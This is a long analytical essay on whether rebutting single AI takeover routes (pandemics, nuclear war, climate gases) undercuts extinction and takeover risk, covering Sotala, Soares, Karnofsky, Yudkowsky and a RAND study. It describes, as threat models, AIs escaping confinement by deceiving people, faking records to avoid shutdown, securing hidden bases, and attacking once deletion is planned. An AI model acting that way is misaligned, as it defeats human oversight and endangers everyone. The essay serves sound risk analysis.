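# Many Routes to AI Takeover and the Rebuttal of Each One Separately

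## What is in dispute when a skeptic rebuts one AI takeover route?

Some researchers warn that a future artificial intelligence (AI) could take control of the world from people, or kill everyone. In 2023, hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other researchers think either outcome is very unlikely, and much of the disagreement is about how an AI would bring it about.

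A proponent of the warning, asked for an example, often names an engineered pandemic, in which the AI designs a lethal disease and arranges its release. The skeptic replies that some people would survive. Michael Vermeer, who studies security threats at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. RAND's study did not dismiss pandemics on that ground alone. The proponent then drops the pandemic and says that the AI would do something else. This looks like dodging to the skeptic, while the proponent, who meant the pandemic only as an example, wonders why the skeptic spent so long on it.

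### The terms

A *route* is one way in which an AI could gain control over humanity or destroy it, such as a cyberattack or an engineered pandemic. Routes are hard to count because one route can combine several techniques. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours lists seven techniques that a power-seeking AI might use, including hacking, making money, persuading or coercing people, and developing new technology, and adds that they could all interact. For example, an AI might steal money by hacking and use it to pay for a laboratory. A skeptic may therefore rebut hacking as a complete plan when the proponent meant it only as one step.

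A *takeover* happens when an AI gains control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies. *Extinction* means the death of every human, so a catastrophe that leaves even a few survivors does not count, since the population might recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also separates extinction from "permanent human disempowerment", in which people lose any real influence over the future and any realistic way of getting it back, possibly while living in comfort.

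A pandemic that left 800,000 survivors would not cause extinction, but it might still allow an AI takeover, since it is hard to see how so few scattered people would win power back from an AI that had planned for them. Vermeer acknowledged that the RAND team set societal collapse aside and looked only for extinction.

A *misaligned AI* is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. For example, a customer-service program rewarded for closing complaints might learn to close them without solving anything, despite having no hostility toward the customers. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, catastrophe likewise requires neither a conscious machine nor a hostile one.

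A *disjunctive risk* occurs if any one of several things happens. For example, a car will not start if the battery is flat, the tank is empty, or the starter motor has failed. A *conjunctive risk* occurs only if several things all happen. A candle burns a house down only if somebody leaves it lit, a curtain hangs close enough to catch, and nobody is there to put the fire out. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an AI example of each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith models catastrophe from power-seeking AI as six conditions that must all hold, while the AI safety researcher Nate Soares models it as a set of conditions, any one of which would be enough.

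Both are simplifications, according to the same entry, and the dispute over routes combines them. Every step in a route has to succeed, so a skeptic can rebut the route by showing that one step would fail. The set of routes is disjunctive, because an AI needs only one that works. Skeptics tend to focus on the steps within a route, while proponents focus on the set of routes. The total probability of takeover can be calculated by combining the two.

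### Three claims of different size

A skeptic who shows that a pandemic would leave survivors may conclude that people can stop worrying about AI. There are at least three claims between that finding and that conclusion: that the pandemic route fails, that every listed route fails, and that takeover is unlikely. Each needs more evidence than the one before.

To show that one route fails, a skeptic needs to understand one mechanism and find one necessary step that would not work. For the pandemic route, this means knowing how diseases spread and how well remote communities could isolate themselves. Specialists can settle such questions, or at least narrow them. But the result applies only to the version they examined, and a rebuttal of an attack with one pathogen may not apply to several released together.

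To show that every listed route fails, a skeptic has to rebut each one separately, and expertise in one does not carry over to the others. An epidemiologist, for example, has no special insight into power grids or financial markets. The skeptic also has to check combinations, and the seven techniques on the 80,000 Hours list make 21 pairs, as well as larger combinations.

To conclude that takeover is unlikely, a skeptic needs either a reason to think the list of routes leaves little out or an argument that does not depend on the list. For example, a skeptic might argue that no AI will become capable enough to carry out any of the routes, or that every route includes a step that people can guard. With such an argument, the skeptic does not have to refute an endless series of scenarios, which would be an unfair demand. But the skeptic's doubt then rests on the general argument, and rebutting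 the pandemic route adds only a little support.

This shortcut is called *piecemeal rebuttal*, which means arguing that one named route would fail and treating that as a reason to doubt the overall risk. Sienicki and Sienicki state the rule it breaks, which is that blocking an essential step can lower the risk from that pathway, but claims about overall risk have to wait until someone has examined the alternatives and the weaknesses that several pathways share.

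The same standard applies to proponents of takeover risk. Evidence for one step in a pathway does not support the whole pathway, and severe disruption is a much weaker finding than extinction. A proponent who moves from "an AI could black out a country" to "an AI could take over" skips as much of the argument as a skeptic who treats rebutting one route as rebutting them all. Replying that the AI would do something else correctly identifies a gap in the skeptic's case, but it is not evidence that the alternative would work.

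### Whether it would attack and whether it could succeed

Skeptics give two different kinds of reason not to worry about AI takeover, often together. The journalist Franzen (2026) gives one of each in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Franzen believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and so would not set out to exterminate it. Franzen also believes that if an AI did attack, people would have many tools to fight back with, including other AIs of similar power on their side. The first belief is about whether an AI would attack and the second is about whether it could succeed, so either could be wrong while the other held.

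People also answer arguments about an AI's motive with objections about its power, or the reverse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI (one more capable than humans) given the job of making paperclips, which converts everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. The story is mostly about motive, and shows how an AI could be destructive without malice. In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, objects that the story wrongly equates intelligence with power, because the factories would need planning permission, interest groups would go to court and activists would block the bulldozers. Walsh may be right about these obstacles, but they don't rebut Bostrom's point about motive, and that point doesn't show that an AI could get the factories built.

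The dispute over routes is about ability: whether a misaligned AI that tries to take over would succeed. Vermeer's team limited its work to this question. Motive is debated separately. *But why would the AI kill us?*, for instance, considers whether an AI wholly indifferent to people would have any reason to destroy them, and answers that it could use the energy and matter in the living world.

Whether AI systems attempt a takeover is not fully separate from whether they would succeed. In one scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI systems move against humans only once they are strong enough to have a fairly large chance of winning, so anything that lowers that chance might also delay the attempt.

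### How the question reached the public in September 2026

For years this was a specialists' argument, until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Gambling with our lives*.

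The replies from colleagues did more damage than the resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, wrote that developers believed their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Franzen cites a poll dated 9 September in which 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, but notes that critics accuse the polling firm of asking leading questions.

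None of the three had named a route. Coxon came closest, warning of systems that could "hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources, but those are abilities, not a plan. GDN Online reported that Hubinger, who rated the risk from existing models as low, "did not spell out how" later ones might wipe people out. Axios urged readers to take the warnings seriously but, in the same item, called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

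Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* sorts experts' fears into two broad paths: people using very powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. Only the second is a takeover in the sense used here. The article also reports that some of the people giving odds of "doom" meant literal extinction, while others meant the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, keeps these outcomes separate. He expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and says that most people could die if that happens.

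Days later, according to Franzen, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. That claim is specific enough for security engineers to dispute, though taking over the internet would still fall some way short of taking control of humanity.

### The case for naming a route, and the case against

Asking for a route is reasonable, because a claim with no mechanism is very hard to test. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that nobody can prove or disprove the futures they describe, only judge how plausible they are. They also found many of the claims bold and poorly supported. A named route is easier to test because experts can check each of its steps. Checking steps in this way allowed Vermeer to reach definite conclusions about pandemics.

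Another objection is that the hazard is too vague. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula in which risk is the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it, and how vulnerable that value is. Benthall asks what the hazard is, "exactly", since "AI" is too broad a term to identify one. Without a specific hazard, nobody can estimate how vulnerable people are or decide what to protect first.

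Some of the vagueness has an innocent explanation. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), discussions of a sudden loss of control tend to produce fewer concrete scenarios and risk models because they usually focus on the earlier problems of preventing superintelligence or aligning it. For someone working on those problems, which weapon the AI would later choose is secondary.

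The reason for resisting the request is that any list of routes may be incomplete. An *unlisted route* is one that nobody in the discussion has described, and 80,000 Hours argues that systems more intelligent than humans could come up with plans that people have not. It compares the problem with forecasting nuclear risk in 1945, when anyone predicting exactly how the danger would unfold would almost certainly have been wrong, but still right to worry. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because by 1945 the bomb existed and had been seen to work, and only the politics were unforeseeable. 80,000 Hours also cites 1933, which fits better. By then Leo Szilard had realised that a nuclear chain reaction could be possible, but he had no concrete idea of what a weapon would look like. He did have a physical mechanism, though, and a skeptic may fairly ask what the equivalent is for AI.

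Walsh calls the appeal to unimaginable plans an annoying catch-22, since only a superintelligence could predict what a superintelligence would do. It comes first in Walsh's list of five scenarios, which runs roughly from the vaguest and least probable to the most precise and most probable. 80,000 Hours ranks the vaguer claim as more likely, because any specific scenario must be less likely than the overall risk that contains it. That holds if the claim is that AI would take over by some means or other, which includes every named route. A claim that AI would use means nobody could have imagined excludes the named routes, and may be as improbable as Walsh thinks. Proponents who say that the AI would do something else do not always make clear which claim they mean.

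One way to get a complete list is to sort routes by who, if anyone, intended the deaths, rather than by method. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer people who respond to extinction warnings with "But how?". They divide every event in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans into five kinds: those nobody intended, and those intended by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. The five are exhaustive, and humanity has to avoid all of them to survive, which makes the risk disjunctive. The categories don't specify how the killing happens. In one of the paper's stories, a robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens from drones; in another, automated border defences escalate into a world war. A skeptic who showed that both stories would fail at some step would not have ruled out any of the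 five categories.

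## Why do some researchers say there are many routes to takeover?

Critch and Tsimerman's five categories cover every case because they leave out how an AI would gain the power to kill. Kaj Sotala had tried to explain that part in a 2018 chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. He was responding to critics who often rejected one key premise of a story about AI catastrophe and then dismissed the whole analysis. Sotala set out several ways each part of the story could come about, so that the case for risk would not depend on any one of them.

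Like the skeptics at RAND, he concentrated on ability and left motive largely aside.

### Sotala's scheme

Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other respects "sufficient to enable [an AI] to achieve complete world domination". Sotala thinks this threshold is too high, because an AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would cause a catastrophe without dominating the world. He therefore adds a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough power to threaten ten million or more deaths worldwide.

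This largely adds a different outcome, since ten million deaths would not by themselves be a takeover. The link to takeover is indirect. Sotala argues that the turmoil could weaken institutions and a later AI project might then go wrong on a larger scale.

**When an AI would turn on people.** He borrows a simple model from the researcher Carl Shulman. An AI that thinks it has a probability P of winning will attack if

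P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

where U is how much the AI values each outcome. Suppose it values success at 100, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 20. It attacks once it rates its chances above 20%. If it then learns that its developers plan to delete it, cooperation might be worth only 5, and it attacks at any chance above 5%. A weak AI could therefore have reason to attack, especially if it expects a stronger rival to move first.

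An AI that depends on people has more to lose by attacking them. An attacker can aim a gun at chosen targets, but a pandemic threatens everyone, including the workers who keep the AI's electricity running. That risk to the AI shrinks as machines become able to run more of the economy without people.

Sotala gives four ways AI could become highly capable. Three are forms of *individual takeoff*, in which one AI pulls far ahead of humanity. In a "hardware overhang", cheap computers are already plentiful when someone finds an efficient algorithm, so thousands or millions of copies can run at once. In a "speed explosion", AIs design ever faster computers to run on, and in an "intelligence explosion", they design ever smarter successors. The fourth is a *collective takeoff*, in which no single AI dominates, but AIs trade with one another until their economy outgrows the human one. He cites a scenario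 in which an AI population equivalent to 30,000 people grows to the equivalent of about 5 billion within a decade.

A *gradual shift in power* can happen without a takeoff, as companies and governments hand over one task after another because machines do the work better or more cheaply. The remaining source is a *crucial capability*, where an AI is unremarkable in most respects but very good at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a summary of the chapter, also lists "something else", which leaves room for other routes.

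His evidence for crucial capabilities is that people can already do enormous damage. The Soviet Union could produce 90 to 100 tons of modified smallpox virus a year, and the 2017 WannaCry program infected more than 230,000 computers and disrupted health care. Mass harm clearly doesn't require superhuman intelligence. But a state ran the Soviet programme, and neither example gave anyone control over humanity.

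In two 2016 posts titled *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, from which the chapter grew, Sotala answers the common objection that people would keep a dangerous AI confined, with no way to act on the world. He argues that confinement can fail in three ways. The AI may escape by tricking people or finding a technical weakness. Its owners may release it. Or it may stay confined and still end up in control because people follow its advice without checking it.

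Owners might release an AI to keep up with competitors, out of sympathy for it, or because they wrongly believe it is safe. They might also be desperate, like a dying person or a government losing a war, and prefer a small chance that the AI will save them to near-certain death or defeat. The chapter also lists criminals and terrorists. Commercial pressure has the best support from experience. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million to a software glitch in 2012, and Sotala points out that firms still trusted trading programs with enormous sums afterward.

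As for an AI that rules from confinement, he notes that crews operating missile defences may have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Officials also have a motive to follow a system's recommendations, since nobody will blame them for it.

In *AI risk model* (2016), Sotala doubts that one group could keep a long lead over its competitors, so he expects several AIs. Each new project is another chance for containment to fail. The AIs might check one another, and Sotala accepts that well-aligned ones could help with defence, but if none of them shares human values, people would just be harmed by the conflict between them.

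When Sotala shared the posts on the forum LessWrong, a skeptic replied to *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that every path left out many things that had to go right for the AI. For example, an AI attempting its first escape would have to avoid the crashes and data corruption that occur in large software projects. The skeptic also said that the humans in these stories stood still, like the partner in a martial arts demonstration. Sotala asked whether the skeptic was assuming that only one AI would ever try to escape, that its creators would never release it, and that it could not take control while confined.

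This is a better version of "it would do something else", because he said what else it would do. It answers the point about a failed first escape, but not the point about unreliable software, which could spoil an attempt on any route.

### Soares and the things that must go right

Nate Soares, now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reached a much stronger conclusion in 2022 by a different argument. He put the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, above 90% within the lifetimes of people alive today. He thinks survival would require a long chain of unlikely events, though some readers had supposed he thought this about catastrophe.

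His conditions for survival fall into three groups:

- The state of the world must allow a good outcome. There has to be some way of using early AGI to prevent disaster, and a leading organisation has to know of it and have time to carry it out before competitors catch up.
- Researchers must solve alignment. They need to see every lethal problem early enough to fix it, and do much of the work before they have an actual AGI to study.
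- The organisation that builds AGI must function well. It has to tell real solutions from fake ones under time pressure, notice warning signs and avoid leaking the technology.

If survival requires A, B and C, then the failure of any one of them is a separate route to disaster. If the three conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of survival would be 12.5%.

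Soares says the conditions are correlated, so he does not multiply their probabilities. A civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Adding problems to the list therefore cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He also allows that some conditions can substitute for others; for example, a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run organisation. His figure of more than 90% rests more on his low opinion of how institutions perform, for which he cites the American response to COVID-19, than on the length of the list.

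Soares uses "or" to join reasons why safety efforts fail, while Sotala uses it to join ways an AI could gain power. If biologists proved that no AI could ever make a dangerous pathogen, Sotala's list would lose an item, but Soares's would be unchanged. If researchers found a dependable way to align AI, much of Soares's list would no longer apply. Every route on Sotala's list would still be physically possible, but the AI would no longer want to take it.

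Soares's argument also needs the premise that a misaligned AGI would win. One reader objected that he treated this as nearly certain without stating it. The reply in that discussion was that evolution never selected human brains for science, so machines built for science should soon outdo them. That may be right, but it is an argument about how strong AI would be, and the list of things that must go right does not support it.

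The two uses are easy to confuse because writers call both "disjunctive". MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses the word for several advantages, such as speed, mathematical ability and ease of adding hardware, any of which could carry an AI past human scientists. It later uses the same word for Soares's many paths to disaster. A proponent who answers a rebuttal of the pandemic route by saying that AI risk is disjunctive may therefore mean any of three claims, and only Sotala's is about other routes.

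### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues that a misaligned AI would win without relying on superhuman intelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes only an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do, and asks how many copies could run.

Karnofsky's figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on the computing power that such a system would need. Training it takes about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The computers used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years) or about 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky compares those 300 million copies with 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

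The result is sensitive to how much computing a copy needs to run, which he set at about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. If a copy needed ten times as much, there would be about 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. He says that using her central estimates throughout would give a higher number of copies but at a later date, because training would also need more computing.

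People could still switch off the servers, and Karnofsky accepts that this makes things harder for the AIs. They would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories safe from shutdown. Human allies, paid or threatened, might rent it for them. AIs running on a company's servers might fake the records to seem to be doing their jobs. If they already operated military drones, they might defend a piece of territory, or offer their help to a government in return for protection. They could use such a base to make money, design weapons, build robots and break into computer systems elsewhere.

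None of these steps requires an exotic invention, although Karnofsky includes bioweapons among his examples of what the AIs might develop. His argument does depend on the assumption that AIs around the world are working together against people, and he leaves the reasons for another time. Under that assumption, he has a sound answer to those who expect rival companies' AIs to keep one another in check, since only the total strength on each side matters. Without it, many of the 300 million copies might be on the human side, as Franzen hopes.

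### Winning by means nobody can predict

In Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose to a superhuman AI even though nobody can say how. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they expect an AI to start by paying or blackmailing people to act for it. It might then hack critical infrastructure to gain leverage, and take control of machinery and robots to gain a physical presence.

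They support the first step with the case of @Truth_Terminal, an AI with an account on X that asked for funds to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency through donations. This shows that an AI can attract money, but its donors gave willingly and openly, which is very different from an AI secretly hiring people to work against humanity.

The book argues that even an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" would win, because it could copy itself almost at once, think faster and work without rest. This is close to Karnofsky's argument. The book goes further and predicts that a superintelligence would invent technologies that people cannot foresee. It describes the technology in its closing scenario, which includes artificial versions of the cell's protein factories, as a best guess at what the laws of physics would allow.

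Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer that scenario as a prediction. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they make much the same point as 80,000 Hours, that any one path is very unlikely but many lead to the same end. They compare this to expecting a strong chess program to win without being able to predict its moves. They therefore already agree with a skeptic who shows that their particular story is improbable.

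The same reasoning makes their claim hard to test, because showing that any one route would fail does not count against it. The claim then depends entirely on the premise that the AI would be overwhelmingly more capable. A reviewer for Lawfare judged that the book does not settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### How many separate routes there are

Sotala's summary table seems to contain many routes. It lists two levels of advantage, nine sources of capability, nine ways to gain autonomy and a choice between one AI and several. If the threshold for attacking is treated as either high or low, there are 2 × 2 × 9 × 9 × 2 = 648 combinations. His four example scenarios are such combinations. In one, Google follows the advice of a confined strategy AI until nobody can stop the company, while the AI sabotages its competitors' projects.

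At the other extreme, the research group AI Impacts describes a single scenario, in which capable AIs with goals unlike ours take control of the future. It treats fast and slow takeovers, and the specific routes, as variants of that scenario.

The useful number lies between these, and it depends on which steps the routes share. A *chokepoint* is a step that many routes share, so that blocking it blocks them all. Two routes are separate if they have no chokepoint in common, apart from the existence of a capable misaligned AI, which every route requires. By that test, two remain:

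- **Seizure.** AIs get out of human control, secure a base that people cannot shut down, and take power against people's will.
- **Handover.** AIs stay where their owners put them and gain authority because people keep giving it to them, until nobody can take it back.

| Items in the scheme | How they relate | Where they belong |
|---|---|---|
| Level of advantage; threshold for attack; number of AIs | Size of outcome, timing and setting | Not routes |
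| Hardware overhang; speed explosion; intelligence explosion; collective takeoff | Restatements of one ability: AIs outgrow people in number, speed or skill | Either route |
| Escape; release through crime, sympathy, desperation or misplaced confidence | Alternatives within one stage: getting free | Seizure |
| Biological warfare; cyberwarfare | Alternatives within a later stage: attacking | Seizure |
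| Gradual shift in power; release for economic reasons; confined but in control | One process under three descriptions | Handover |
| Social manipulation | Listed twice, as a way to escape and as a weapon | Either route |

Some of these placements are debatable. Sotala joins the three forms of individual takeoff with "or" in his diagram, but his text explains that each can contribute to the others. For example, faster AIs would find better algorithms sooner, and better algorithms would let more copies run on the same computers. All three are effects of AIs becoming good at improving AI, and would be much less likely if that proved impossible.

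Biological and cyber attacks are more plausibly separate routes, because a vaccine doesn't protect a power grid. They are real alternatives at the attack stage, and defenders have to prepare for both. But an AI that tried either would first have to get free and keep running while people looked for it. Karnofsky's options also fall into stages. Human allies, faked records and drones are different ways of getting a headquarters, while weapons and robots are different ways of using one. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples are mostly stages too, since the payments and blackmail come before the control of robots.

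Every seizure therefore requires securing a base, which gives defenders one step to guard. That may be hard, since Karnofsky expects AIs to spread across several sites, some of them hidden on servers that people believe they control. Handover skips this step. No alarm goes off when a company follows an AI's good advice, and the AI needs no hidden servers because its owners pay for the ones it runs on.

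Either route could happen without the other, but their chances are not independent. Both become more likely as AIs improve, so general ability is a *common cause*, a single factor that makes many routes more likely. A partial handover would also make seizure easier. In Karnofsky's main scenario, people put AIs to work throughout the economy, possibly in charge of robots and weapons, well before the AIs turn on them. Sotala likewise points out that an AI that had gradually gained a lot of power might then find a way to become far more powerful.

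## What do rebuttals of single routes establish?

Seizure and handover both take many steps, but most public rebuttals address only one step, the moment when the AI attacks. Popular scenarios encourage this focus. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) opens with an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war and an Earth turned into paperclip factories, and a reader who finds all three far-fetched may stop worrying about AI takeover.

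Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND took such scenarios more seriously than most skeptics do. In their May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, they did the calculations for three routes.

### What RAND tested

The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. The three researchers then tried to disprove their hypothesis by asking how an AI might exploit nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change, which people commonly regard as existential threats.

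The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis easy to defend, because a scenario that might kill everyone does not refute it. Even if the hypothesis had survived every test, extinction could still have been fairly likely. The team did not estimate the probability of extinction. Vermeer notes that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and doubts that such figures help policymakers.

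The nuclear war route came closest to being fully rebutted. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the RAND report at length, lists the three ways the team thought AI might lead to a launch. A government might deliberately give AI a part in its launch decisions. An AI might deceive people with launch authority, with propaganda about an adversary or with falsified technical data. Or, if safeguards weakened in future, an AI might gain unauthorised control through computer networks.

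The team then gave the AI more than any of these would be likely to give it, by supposing that it could launch all of the 12,000 or so warheads that nine countries hold. Some people would probably still survive. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the areas with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

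This is a strong form of rebuttal because it doesn't require guessing how clever the AI would be. But it does depend on the size of the arsenal, which is a political choice and can change faster than the amount of fuel in the world's cities. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and an AI with its own factories might build more. Other researchers also disagree with the verdict. Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) reports that an October 2026 study in The Lancet named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as dangers that could end humanity by 2100. However, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that the likelihood of both remains low.

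**Engineered disease** was harder to dismiss. The team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them separately. If 4,000 survivors are enough to revive the species, the AI would have to kill all but about one person in two million.

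It would also have to do this after the workers who maintain power stations and data centres had died or fled. The team expected the infrastructure AI now depends on would "almost certainly shut down" at that point. They could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, and did not rule it out.

The finding for climate change was the opposite of the one for nuclear war. Extra carbon dioxide would not be enough to make all of Earth uninhabitable, because people could move to the poles. But factories can make other gases that trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, would be enough.

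In their report, the team called this a "potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. Living far apart protects people from bombs and, to some extent, from disease, but not from a change in the atmosphere they all share. The practical obstacle is that somebody would have to produce chemicals on an enormous scale without anyone noticing and stopping it.

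### The verdict

Drawing on all three scenarios, the team identified four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as launch systems or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

An AI that lacked any one of these four would fail, so each is a possible point at which to stop it. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, but that nobody can rule it out.

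They also gave reasons not to test each method in isolation. A capable adversary might use several together, they wrote, so a disease might not have to be more than 99% lethal if nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres followed. The strikes would do little against scattered villages, so dispersal would still help. But a collapsed society would be less able to withstand the next natural catastrophe, and the team thought the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to repopulate. That weakens their conclusion about nuclear war, which depends on survivors being able to recover.

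Vermeer opposes halting AI development, arguing that people value its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. The article recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. Most of these measures would be worth taking even if AI posed no threat. The argument against a halt is weaker, because "very hard" is not a probability, and nobody can weigh a catastrophe against the benefits of AI without at least a rough idea of how likely the catastrophe is.

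### Control needs far fewer deaths than extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit in Amsterdam, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It first objected that RAND had given no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three fields. In its view, the RAND team had tried to predict how something much smarter than themselves would think and act.

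This is only partly fair. The team's general reason for doubting extinction, that people are numerous and dispersed, applies to any weapon that has to reach its victims place by place, including weapons nobody listed. But greenhouse gases are an exception, which the team found only because it had chosen to study the climate. It might have found another if it had studied a fourth or fifth field.

The Observatory's second objection was that an AI does not need to kill everyone to gain control. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The same ratio today, about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants, would mean about a million deaths worldwide, compared with roughly eight billion for extinction.

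The ratio makes conquest look easier than it was. Germany had invaded four days before the bombing, its troops were already deep inside the country, and it threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The bombing gave the Dutch a reason to stop fighting, but Germany needed its army to govern them, and an AI would need something to take the army's place. The occupation was also not an irreversible takeover, since it ended in 1945. But it took foreign armies to free the Dutch, and humanity would have no outside allies.

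The example exposes a gap in RAND's analysis. Most Dutch officials and workers stayed in their jobs during the occupation, so Germany did not have to replace them. An AI that ruled by threats could likewise keep the people who maintain its power supply. At least at first, it would not need the fourth item on RAND's list, the ability to operate without human maintainers, which an AI needs only if it kills them.

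The Observatory adds that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. RAND's obstacles would then matter less, because an AI that already governed would have no inspectors to hide its chemical plants from and could build robots to replace its workers before harming them. Vermeer's team asked whether an AI could kill everyone while people still ran the world, but not whether people would stay in control.

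Handover escapes the analysis altogether. Nobody has to die at any stage of it, so counting survivors cannot rebut it.

None of this shows that an AI could take control. The Observatory concedes that its account is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it. It still calls RAND's main conclusion "vastly overconfident", which seems too harsh. "Very hard" is a reasonable and suitably hedged judgement about killing everyone directly. It would be overconfident only as a judgement about takeover, and Vermeer's headline question, whether AI could "kill off humans", gives readers no reason to take it that way.

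The Observatory praised RAND for concentrating on what AI could do rather than on whether its goals would match ours. It also pointed out that the full report is more worrying than Vermeer's article, because RAND's team regarded two of the three nuclear scenarios, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks. In the team's view, they fell short of extinction only because a single nuclear winter was unlikely to kill everyone.

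### Can critics name another tool?

A reader of the Observatory's reply on LessWrong accused it of moving the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately considered only extinction. The reader accepted that nobody can reason like a superhuman mind, but argued that even such a mind "would only have a limited set of tools" and that critics should start by naming a strategy RAND had missed.

Asking for a scenario is a fair way to test RAND's hypothesis that nobody can describe one of a certain kind, since a single description would disprove it. The point about tools is also sound, because intelligence does not create energy or raw materials, and an AI has to work with what exists. But an AI can still combine a few tools into many different plans.

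The Observatory's side answered that whoever controls a population can order part of it to kill the rest, or have a small group build weapons under some pretext. That explains how extinction could follow from control, but not how the AI would get control. The original reply had suggested that an AI might get it by manipulating social and traditional media until people no longer wanted to resist, and by robbing banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hiring people to do whatever it needed.

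These are ordinary tools, and RAND had already included persuasion among its four requirements, so the critics had extended an existing requirement rather than really adding a new one. Researchers can investigate how many people would carry out an AI's plan for money without asking questions or alerting anyone, though they cannot investigate the private strategy of a superintelligence. If very few people would do it, the hiring plan would fail, whichever weapon it was meant to produce.

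### Rebuttals that rest on what AI cannot yet do

Other skeptics argue from the weakness of existing systems. The economics blogger Noah Smith did so in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (Noahpinion, 2023), a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind such chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text.

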